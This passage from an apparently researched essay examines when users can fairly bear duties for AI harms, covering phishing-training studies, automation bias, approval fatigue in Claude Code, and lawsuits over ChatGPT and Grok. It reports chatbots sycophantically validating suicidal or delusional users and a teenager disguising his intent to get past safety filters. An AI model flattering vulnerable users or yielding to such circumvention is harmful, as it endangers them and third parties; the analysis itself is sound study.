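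Together with the Hand formula and the warning about responsibility without power, this suggests four conditions for a fair duty on a user: the user has the knowledge, the ability and the authority to prevent the harm, and the burden of doing so is reasonable.

Knowledge means that the user knows about the particular kind of risk or could easily find out about it. A general statement that AI makes mistakes seldom gives users that knowledge. If only actual knowledge counted, people could avoid responsibility by staying ignorant. Reed and colleagues describe how a firm that monitors its AI closely creates evidence that it knew about a fault, while a firm that barely monitors it can plausibly deny knowing. The duty to find out should therefore be heaviest for developers and large deployers, which can test a product thousands of times.

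Ability means the user can do something that would reduce the harm. The father in the pharmacy case could read the label on a bottle, but he could not test whether the assistant mixed up syrup strengths. How well people can check AI output in practice is a separate question, and a duty that seems reasonable may fail this condition once people try to carry it out.

Authority means that the user is allowed to act on what they find. Someone at home can usually ignore a chatbot or stop using it. A pharmacist whose employer requires her to use an AI tool may recognise a bad recommendation and still be unable to reject it, pause the tool or take the time to investigate. In that case, her employer still has the power to prevent the harm, so it should also keep the duty to do so.

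The cost of care is reasonable if it is less than the harm the care can be expected to prevent. The cost has to include users' time, as Herley insisted, and the harm has to include losses to third parties. Leaving out third parties understates the harm a careless user can do. For the father's check, the harm should include the danger to his daughter, not just his own losses if she falls ill.

The four conditions require ability, as Porter and colleagues' test for a duty does, but they address power and burden more directly. The lawyer with the doubtful citation meets all four if she knows that the tool invents cases, has a database to check them in, and decides what to file. A fraudster also meets all four, because he knows his own purpose and can refrain. The father meets three, but may not meet the knowledge condition, because he had asked a pharmacy and had no sign that its answer was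 wrong. The pharmacy chain could have made the duty fairer by having the assistant tell him to compare the strength printed on his bottle with the strength the assistant had assumed.

A company can sometimes make an otherwise unfair duty fair by obtaining the knowledge needed to meet it. Reed and colleagues give an example from British financial regulation. A financial firm that outsources a service must ensure that the supplier discloses developments that could seriously affect its work and gives auditors access to its data and premises. The rule led suppliers to offer special terms for financial firms. A bank can use its bargaining power to obtain this information, but an individual who clicks to accept a chatbot's terms has no comparable power.

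Meeting the four conditions does not always justify a duty. A woman could reduce the risk of sexual deepfakes by never posting a photograph of herself. She may know about the risk, be able and free to stay offline, and not much mind doing so. Most people would still say that the duty belongs to whoever makes the images and to the companies that make it easy. Economists can count her lost freedom, which may be a large loss, as a reason against giving her the duty. But the objection holds whatever the size of that loss, because she has done nothing that calls for a precaution. The four conditions work best for people who choose to use a product and give much less reason to impose duties on third parties.

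### When everyone can point to someone else

If developers, deployers and users can all meet the conditions, several parties may have a duty to prevent the same harm. Each can then blame the others, which is the "problem of many hands" that Kroll and colleagues describe. Saeri and colleagues warn of an "accountability sink", in which many parties share responsibility but none accepts it. They add that competition gives developers reasons to neglect safety and to press governments for weaker rules, so developers and governments, the two groups that experts consider most responsible, could both fail.

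One remedy is to give each party a specific task, because telling them all to "ensure safe use" would let each blame the others. A rule could require the developer to test for known kinds of dosing error, the pharmacy to decide which medical questions the assistant may answer, and the user to compare one number with a label. If a child then received the wrong dose, an investigator could check whether each party had done its task.

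A backup duty also should not cancel a primary one. Saeri and colleagues conclude that other parties should add further layers of defence without replacing those of developers and governments. The father's failure to read the label might reduce what he can fairly demand for his own losses, but it does not excuse the pharmacy for skipping its tests or justify denying his daughter compensation.

The British scam rule shows that sharing liability can work when each party's share is clear. A victim claims from the bank that sent the money, and the receiving bank covers half. The victim does not have to prove which bank was more careless, and firms close 82 per cent of claims within five business days. An equal split will sometimes be unfair to one of the banks, but both know in advance that they will pay, so neither gains much by arguing that the other should have stopped the fraud. The rule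 leaves out the online platforms and phone companies through which fraudsters reach many victims, so those companies have less reason to help prevent fraud.

AI would be harder to organise this way. British banks belong to the same payment system and answer to the same regulators, while an AI product may combine a foreign developer's model with software from several other firms. Reed and colleagues warn that foreign governments may object if national regulators try to impose duties on those suppliers.

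When a harm results from choices that were each reasonable, nobody has breached a duty, but someone still has to bear the loss. Calabresi's test would place that loss on the party best able to learn from the accident and make the next one less likely. For the overdose, that would usually be the pharmacy chain or the developer, because either could check thousands of conversations for the same error, while the father has seen only one.

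## Can users do what they are asked to do?

The worked examples above used invented figures, in which the lawyer's check caught every false citation and taxpayers halved their risk by checking their forms. Researchers have measured how well people actually do four tasks that companies and employers give them: spotting phishing emails, noticing wrong AI answers, heeding warnings, and approving an AI agent's actions. People do all four less well than these duties require, though some results show what would help.

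### Spotting phishing emails

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports on a large logistics and finance company that sent eight fake phishing emails to each of more than 14,000 employees from July 2019 to October 2020. When employees in one half of the sample fell for an email, their browser opened a training page with the clues they had missed, a video and quizzes, which the other half never saw. The half with training did worse, clicking 3,593 times against 3,087 for the others, and going on to do something dangerous, such as entering a password, 2,730 times against 2,155.

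Nobody had to read the page, so the experiment does not show whether compulsory training would work. The result may have been poor partly because the page reassured some people. In a questionnaire, 43 per cent of the respondents who remembered the page said that seeing it had made them feel safe.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, report a slightly better result from UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital group that sent 19,789 employees one fake phishing email a month for eight months. It randomly assigned each employee to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked. Training lowered the average failure rate by 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more, since a fake message about an Outlook password fooled 1.8 per cent of recipients and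 one about holiday policy fooled 30.8 per cent. By the end, 56 per cent of employees had clicked at least once. Employees who had just taken the required annual security course did no better than those who were overdue for it.

The 1.7-point figure probably understates how much training helps people who pay attention to it. It is an average over everyone in the training groups, including employees who had not yet clicked and so had seen no training. Over half of the training sessions also ended within ten seconds. Employees who finished an interactive lesson had 19 per cent lower odds of a later click than those who received one but didn't finish it. This may be because careful people are more likely to finish lessons. Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because employees who finished a plain web page showed no such advantage. But an interactive lesson takes more effort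 to finish, so finishing one may be a better sign of a careful person.

Some studies report more encouraging results. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies for a year and found that those who failed a test and completed follow-up training were 70 per cent less likely to repeat the mistake. Without an untrained group for comparison, it is hard to attribute a fall like this to training. Some emails can fool 17 times as many people as others, so an employee can appear to improve because the next email was less convincing.

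People also differ in how likely they are to click on phishing emails. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied 17 simulated phishing campaigns at an American university with 19,341 employees. Someone who clicked in one campaign had a 20 per cent chance of clicking in the next, compared with 9 per cent for someone who hadn't. Most of that gap reflected lasting differences between employees. Clicking and then seeing a lesson seems to have raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Lessons that explained how the email played on emotions, or that urged people to report such emails, largely removed this increase. Every employee who clicked saw a lesson, so the study could compare lessons with one another but not with having no lesson.

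Employees did much better when the company asked less of them. Lain and colleagues also tested a warning banner above emails that looked suspicious. Employees without the banner clicked 3,964 times, those with a short banner 1,427 times and those with a detailed one 1,289 times. If the groups were of similar size, either banner prevented about two-thirds of clicks. The benefit would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers put the banners on emails they knew to be phishing, whereas a real filter misses some attacks and flags some harmless messages.

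The company had also given employees a button for reporting suspicious emails, and they kept using it throughout the 15 months. About 68 per cent of their reports were accurate. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a phishing email reached 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it, and the first report would very probably arrive within five minutes.

### Noticing wrong AI answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, looked for it in three experiments in which 1,372 people solved reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

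In the first experiment, people with the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when its answer was right, and 15 points less accurate when its answer was wrong. They consulted it on more than half of the puzzles. Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that people who had consulted the chatbot adopted its wrong answers more than 80 per cent of the time. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after its wrong answers had misled them.

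Trusting the chatbot was not foolish, however, because on these figures access to it would raise a person's average accuracy as long as it was right more than 37.5 per cent of the time. People can gain a lot from a tool while being very poor at catching its mistakes, but a duty to check its output depends on their ability to catch them.

The third experiment was a small test of the moral hazard argument. It paid people for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. Payment and feedback helped, but wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered accuracy. A small payment for a puzzle is a much weaker incentive than the fear of harming a child, but the father in the pharmacy case would have had no feedback.

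Professionals have more knowledge with which to check AI output, but they still miss many errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Expertise helped a great deal, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

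Training in AI did not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had each completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower on average than the rest. Because the other three recommendations were sound, the gap on the flawed cases was presumably about twice as large. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

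*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found less deference. Medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. They abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent, and corrected a mistake in 29. The 7 per cent understates how often they gave way to wrong advice, because it is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right. Even so, they usually kept to their own view when the AI disagreed, perhaps because they had already committed to an estimate. Time pressure did not make them give way more often, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

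Evidence from real clinics is also somewhat reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, which suggests that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments. But this does not show how many wrong assessments the doctors would have caught.

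### Heeding warnings

If people don't notice errors unprompted, the simplest remedy is to warn them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this on sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter users and agree with them. They had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some people saw no label. Others saw a banner throughout the conversation saying that the chatbot was an AI, that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that such agreement could also harm their relationships and well-being.

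Telling people that the chatbot was an AI had no measurable effect. The two more explicit banners made people trust it a little less and feel less inclined to use it again. People who saw these banners apparently understood the warning but still took the chatbot's advice, since they were about as convinced that they had been in the right, and about as willing to apologise, as people who saw no label.

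The experiment does not rule out a small benefit from the warnings. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that the smallest effect worth caring about was 0.15 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures the normal spread of people's answers. The results are compatible with an improvement of up to 0.20 standard deviations in how far people thought they were in the right. Their conclusion that explicit warnings do not "reliably" reduce the chatbot's influence is therefore fair, but saying that the warnings did nothing would be too strong.

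Flattery may be harder to discount than a factual mistake, because people want to believe it. But the evidence that general warnings help with factual mistakes is not much better. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of whether people doubt, check and rely on AI answers, and finds that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures studied. In one experiment, medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes followed its diagnostic advice about as much as students who did not. In another, with 508 people, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues told some participants that a chatbot explaining nanoparticles in sunscreen had learned from uncertain data. This made no significant difference to how credible they found it, and their existing attitudes mattered more. The experiment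 measured opinions, so we don't know whether the warning would have led anyone to check what the chatbot said.

Some companies may be dropping medical warnings from their chatbots' answers. eMarketer's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* reports on a study that tested models from about 15 developers on 500 health questions. Only 1 per cent of the answers from 2025 included a warning that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. Because general warnings achieve little, removing them may have done less harm than it appears to, but it also gives users who know nothing about chatbots less reason to learn about their limits.

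The phishing banner worked far better than these notices, most likely because it marked the dangerous emails instead of appearing on everything.

### Approving an agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands on a user's computer and change files. It originally asked for approval before doing either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve.

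Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these prompts. By June 2026, 62 per cent of users had at some point switched the prompts off or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

If 99 per cent of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of them, so an approval rate of 97 per cent doesn't prove that anyone is careless. To find out whether people were reviewing commands, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Some of that fall may be because people who click through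 quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts.

Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated classifier, which blocks actions it rates as harmful. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. The testers refused only six of the commands it let through, so adding the testers as a second check would have raised the total to 943.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose by approving a command. An engineer guarding her employer's customer database would probably be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was arguing for a change that lets its product run longer without interruption. It does offer some evidence from real work. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per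 cent of those with the classifier. But users had chosen which mode to work in, and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work.

The size of the gap still makes it hard to defend routine approval prompts as a serious safeguard. Even if careful engineers refused four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would let through nearly half. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is easier to defend because such changes are rarer and mistakes do much more harm.

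### Why better models are harder to check

Suppose a share e of a model's outputs is wrong, and a user who reviews an output notices a share d of the errors. For each error caught, the user has to review

(1 − e) / (e × d)

correct outputs. The table shows what happens as errors become rarer and harder to notice. The error rates are invented, as are the first two detection rates. The last detection rate is that of Anthropic's testers.

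| Outputs that are wrong | Errors the user notices | Correct outputs reviewed per error caught | Time spent on them, at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 80% | 11 | 6 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 198 | 1 hour 39 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 13.6% | about 7,350 | 61 hours |

At Herley's rate of $14.50 an hour, a 30-second check costs 12 cents. The check is worthwhile if an error would cost more than about $1.50 with the worst model in the table, or about $890 with the best.

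Users are still much safer with the best model than with the worst, because the errors they miss fall from 20 per 1,000 outputs to fewer than one. But nearly all of that improvement comes from the developer. The user's checking prevents 80 errors per 1,000 outputs with the worst model and about one per 7,350 outputs with the best.

Users detect a smaller share of errors as models improve, for two reasons. As Bainbridge argued about automation, people cannot keep watching effectively for something that hardly ever happens. The remaining errors are also harder to see, because developers find the obvious ones first and a capable model's wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. Few experiments have varied the error rate while keeping the task the same, so it is uncertain how fast the detection rate falls.

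Checking a model's work is also difficult when the model is better at the task than the person checking it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4 while they worked through written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors scored 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors. In two later trials that *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, doctors improved with AI but did not clearly outperform the AI working alone. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which members of the public using leading models identified medical conditions less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people using their ordinary sources.

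Written cases favour the model, because a doctor in a clinic can examine the patient and notice things that nobody wrote down. Suppose, though, that the model really is better. It is right in 90 per cent of cases and a doctor in 75 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. The model is then right and the doctor wrong in 22.5 per cent of cases, and the reverse is true in 7.5 per cent. If the doctor cannot tell which kind of disagreement she is in, she will be right three times as often by deferring to the model as by overruling it. But if she always defers, the hospital is paying for a review that catches none of the model's errors.

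Her review is useful only if she can tell the two kinds of disagreement apart. She might have information about the patient that the model lacks, or a source to check the answer against.

### When people check well

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors working in dermatology 16 questions each. The doctors first answered alone. They then saw an AI answer with links to guidelines, textbooks and case reports, judged whether these sources supported the AI answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 of their own mistakes and abandoned 23 correct answers.

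When the AI was wrong and the doctor had initially been right, doctors who saw no support for the AI's answer in the sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Doctors who thought a source supported the AI's answer kept their own in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the sources were not randomly assigned, so the wrong answers that seemed to have support may also have been more persuasive. Still, 23 of 25 is better than almost any other result in this field, and these doctors had both sources to check the AI's answer against and instructions to do so.

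Blanchard and colleagues report a similar pattern in other experiments. Sources and visible inconsistencies made people less likely to rely on wrong answers. Explanations alone made them more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, probably because an explanation makes an answer feel complete without making it easier to check. In another study, people became better at catching an AI system's errors on three tasks when they were given a description of where that system tended to fail. Such a description is much more useful than a general warning that the system makes mistakes, but only the developer or deployer is likely to know enough to write it.

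Having more time can also help users. In one of the trials in *AI Consilium*, doctors who used GPT-4 to decide on patients' care scored higher than doctors who didn't, but took longer. An employer that adopts AI mainly to save time may therefore make reviewers less useful by giving them less time.

People also seem to pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39 per cent of these plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual actions. Plans are written in ordinary language, and users can compare them with what they wanted. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rate is not evidence that they would spot a dangerous plan.

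### Duties that people can carry out

The evidence supports asking employees to report suspicious emails, since an employer needs only a few of them to notice. There is also some indirect support for asking users to check one specific detail against something outside the AI's answer, such as the strength printed on a bottle of paracetamol or a case in a legal database. It is indirect because the experiments tested sources and descriptions of failures, not a pharmacy's instruction to a parent. It is reasonable to require professionals to review AI advice if they have the time, the expertise and independent information about the case.

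Three common duties fail the ability condition as a main line of defence: recognising every phishing email, judging an unfamiliar answer by reading it, and approving dozens or hundreds of commands a day. People should still refuse a command they can see is dangerous, but a company cannot reasonably rely on them to notice the danger. None of this excuses deliberate misuse.

Nobody has yet properly tested whether people catch more AI errors when they have to bear the losses. Shaw and Nave came closest, using puzzles and small payments. A travel company with a booking assistant could run a better trial. It would randomly decide which customers get a refund if the assistant makes a mistake, and clearly tell each customer whether they would get one, since most British consumers did not know about the refund rule for payment scams. It would separately decide which customers see a general notice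 and which are asked to compare the date on the booking with the date they requested. The company would occasionally plant an error in the assistant's bookings and correct it before any money moved.

The company would count the errors customers caught, the correct bookings they rejected and the time they spent. If 14 per cent of customers normally caught the error, about 600 customers in each of the four groups would usually be enough to detect a rise to 20 per cent. The trial should last for months, because attention can fade even within one session. If customers with a refund caught far fewer errors, that would strengthen the argument for leaving some losses with users. If the refund made little difference and the specific request made a large one, the request would be a better way to prevent mistakes than making customers pay for them.

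## When the user breaks the rules or is vulnerable

The discussion so far of what users can manage has assumed that they mean well and are able to take precautions. But some users deceive a chatbot to get around its safeguards, some use it to hurt others, and some are too young or too ill to protect themselves. When someone sues over such a case, the company often responds that the user misused the product or broke its terms of use.

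How much that reply should count depends partly on who was hurt. A user may harm himself, harm someone else, or be harmed through ordinary use that broke no rule. His fault can reduce the compensation he or his family recovers, but it doesn't justify paying less to a stranger he attacked.

### Misuse that a company should expect

Product liability law deals with disobedient users through foreseeable misuse, which is improper use that a maker could have expected and so may have to design against. People stand on chairs to change light bulbs, so a chair should hold a standing adult, though its maker need not make the backrest safe to balance on. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse clears the maker completely only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and so should count as the sole cause of the harm. Foreseeable misuse can still reduce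 the damages under comparative fault, which divides them according to each party's share of the fault.

A maker who can foresee a misuse does not have to do everything possible to prevent it. Everyone can foresee stabbings with kitchen knives, yet shops may sell sharp knives. The maker owes reasonable precautions, so the Hand formula's comparison of the burden of a precaution with the expected harm applies here too.

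A company that forbids a particular use in its terms evidently expected some people to try it, which makes it harder to call that use unforeseeable. The ban doesn't prove the company was careless, and courts would discourage companies from writing clear rules if they treated it as proof.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, first used ChatGPT for homework. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, after months of increasingly personal conversations with it. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. Their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), describes the case as the first wrongful death lawsuit against OpenAI.

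The Raines blame the humanlike manner and sycophancy of GPT-4o, the model their son was using (Fortune, 2025). They allege that its replies validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI had the means to see this happening. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their claim that the company's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, while ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. The figure of 1,275 is hard to interpret without the transcripts, because a reply urging him to call a crisis line could count as a mention.

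In October 2025 the family also accused OpenAI of relaxing its safeguards on conversations about self-harm in the months before Adam died. Ostrovsky (2025) reported in TIME that this changed their theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges a defective design and a failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence.

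OpenAI answered on 25 November, calling the death a tragedy and denying that ChatGPT had caused it. It attributed the harm, at least in part, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted by TechSpot. It cited a term that bars users from seeking advice about self-harm, and another under which they agree not to treat output as "a sole source of truth or factual information".

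According to Carrier Management, the company's lawyers also cited the chat history, saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. They said he had told it that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that people in his life had ignored his cries for help. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, they also said he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the safety filters.

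The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". OpenAI replied in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had quoted selected parts of the chats, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. In December the family chose to keep only some of the transcripts sealed.

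### The San Francisco proceeding

No court has yet decided whose account of Adam's death is right. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge joined the Raines' case with 11 others against OpenAI as coordination proceeding No. 5431, the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported joining the cases and Matthew Raine opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases until a new judge took over.

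That judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers in August to lead the plaintiffs' side. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports the appointment and lists Microsoft as a defendant too. By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest comes from Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026. Habib alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death in conversations with his son, and that it neither ended them nor alerted anyone when the boy asked whether he should kill himself. "If my son knew that there was a risk, he wouldn't have touched it," Habib said.

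A central question for Judge Schulman is whether ChatGPT is a product. Courts have usually treated software as a service, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out, and strict product liability does not cover services. OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service". The families reply that they are suing over design choices. In 2025 a federal court in Florida accepted a similar argument against the chatbot company Character.AI in another case involving a teenager's suicide, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). That ruling only let the case continue, and it does not bind a California court. If OpenAI wins on this point, the families will still have their negligence claims.

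### Weighing OpenAI's defence

OpenAI's strongest argument is about causation. Suicide usually has several causes, and a teenager who had thought about it for years might have died whatever a chatbot wrote. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions such as hospitals and jails that had the person in their care. But the Raines only have to show that ChatGPT was a substantial cause, not the only one. Adam's history helps both sides. It makes other causes more likely, but OpenAI itself says he had told ChatGPT about it, so the company's system held the evidence that he was at high risk.

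The 100 referrals suggest that the safeguards often worked as intended, but they also mean that the software detected signs of a crisis more than 100 times and then, apparently, continued the conversation. The content of the next few replies after each referral matters more than the total number of referrals, and the transcripts should show it.

The harder a safeguard was to get around, the more its circumvention excuses the company. Nobody can expect a developer to anticipate a trick that takes a team of experts several weeks, but the developer should expect one that a distressed 16-year-old finds by himself, because other teenagers will find it too. If OpenAI really had relaxed its safeguards, he also had less to get around.

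The terms of use add little to the defence. A rule against asking about suicide places a duty on the people least able to meet it. The "sole source of truth" clause concerns false information, but the Raines complain mainly of encouragement.

The family replies that OpenAI saw the pattern and had designed the behaviour. But National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that nobody knows precisely why a model chooses one word over another. Plaintiffs may therefore struggle to trace a harmful reply to a particular design decision, or to prove that a different design would have prevented it. Developers can still measure a model's general tendencies and retrain it. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. If such tests were feasible before Adam died, OpenAI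 will need a good explanation for not having relied on them.

Misuse should not be a complete defence if the Raines can prove their allegations, especially that OpenAI weakened its safeguards while its own system was flagging messages like Adam's. If the transcripts instead show persistent deception by Adam and consistent refusals by ChatGPT, OpenAI's case will be much stronger than it looks now.

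### Ordinary users

Some of the people suing OpenAI broke no obvious rule. Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) for Allan Brooks alleges that he had no history of mental illness when conversations with ChatGPT drew him into delusions that damaged his finances and reputation. The group's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) for Jacob Irwin alleges that he came to believe in a theory of faster-than-light travel and spent 63 days in psychiatric facilities.

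Other cases look more like the paracetamol overdose. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports on a woman who died after, according to her parents, ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that controlled her seizures. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a man says bad medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs.

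In the two medical cases, OpenAI can argue that the user should have asked a doctor. This argument has some force, since most adults know that stopping a prescribed medicine can be dangerous, and calling a doctor takes little effort compared with the risk. The argument is much weaker against Brooks and Irwin. A person who is becoming deluded is losing the ability to notice it, so a duty to check the output fails the ability condition.

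Brooks and Irwin also complain that OpenAI gave them no warning. This complaint is probably weaker than the one about the chatbot's design, because explicit warnings did not reliably reduce a sycophantic chatbot's influence in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues.

Eight American states have sued OpenAI on grounds that depend less on how any one user behaved. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed suit on 14 October 2026. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main charge is that the company told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. The states cite encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice, delusions and poor tax advice. They also object to the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that OpenAI claimed for its app, and allege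 that users can easily get round some of its safeguards.

A company accused of misleading its customers cannot defend itself just by saying that some of them broke the rules. OpenAI can reply that it has always told users that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and that general statements about caring for safety are too vague to be false. The eight states' lawsuits also share lawyers and large identical passages, so they are weaker evidence than eight independent investigations would be. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida had already sued in June, seeking to hold Altman personally liable.

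### When the user attacks someone else

In April 2025 a gunman opened fire at Florida State University. A woman has sued OpenAI on behalf of one of the victims, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and that it had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

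If his questions looked ordinary, this is a good defence. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument from missing context about phishing, a much less serious crime. American law also does not usually require anyone to warn the public about a stranger. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens. OpenAI is not its users' therapist, and a user planning a mass shooting may never name a victim.

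"Could not have known" is a factual claim, however, and may not hold in other cases. On 10 February 2026 a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to Michigan Public (2026), victims' families allege that OpenAI had already flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and did not report it. Edelson PC, which also represents these families, says the shooter then opened a second account and continued the same conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and Altman apologised publicly.

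In new lawsuits in September, the families made the more serious allegation that officials responsible for OpenAI's public relations overrode its safety team's recommendation to refer the account to the authorities. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this account. Even without that allegation, a company that has flagged an account for planning gun violence can hardly claim it was unaware of the danger. However, it can argue that most people whose accounts it flags never hurt anyone, and that reporting all of them would expose many harmless people to the police.

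Courts should also ask what a company of that size ought to have noticed. Otherwise, the company could escape liability by not looking, like the firms Reed and colleagues describe.

Some users are at risk themselves and also endanger others. In August 2025 a former tech worker named Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two lawsuits over the deaths, one for his estate and one for hers. His estate alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that his mother was spying on him. Her estate has the stronger claim because she wasn't using ChatGPT, so OpenAI can't argue that she misused it. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause his estate's case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*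 (2026), but the ruling concerned its overlap with the state case, not who was to blame.

### Images made with Grok

Early in 2026 many users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real women into sexualised images. Musk responded by warning users that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face "the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it.

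This was right about the users, who chose the photograph, wrote the request and knew that the woman had not agreed. But it was a weak safety measure, because punishment comes after the image exists and reaches only the users whom someone identifies. xAI also cannot claim that it lacked context, as a company might with a phishing email. Its own system received both the photograph and the request to undress the woman, and the image it produced was itself the harm.

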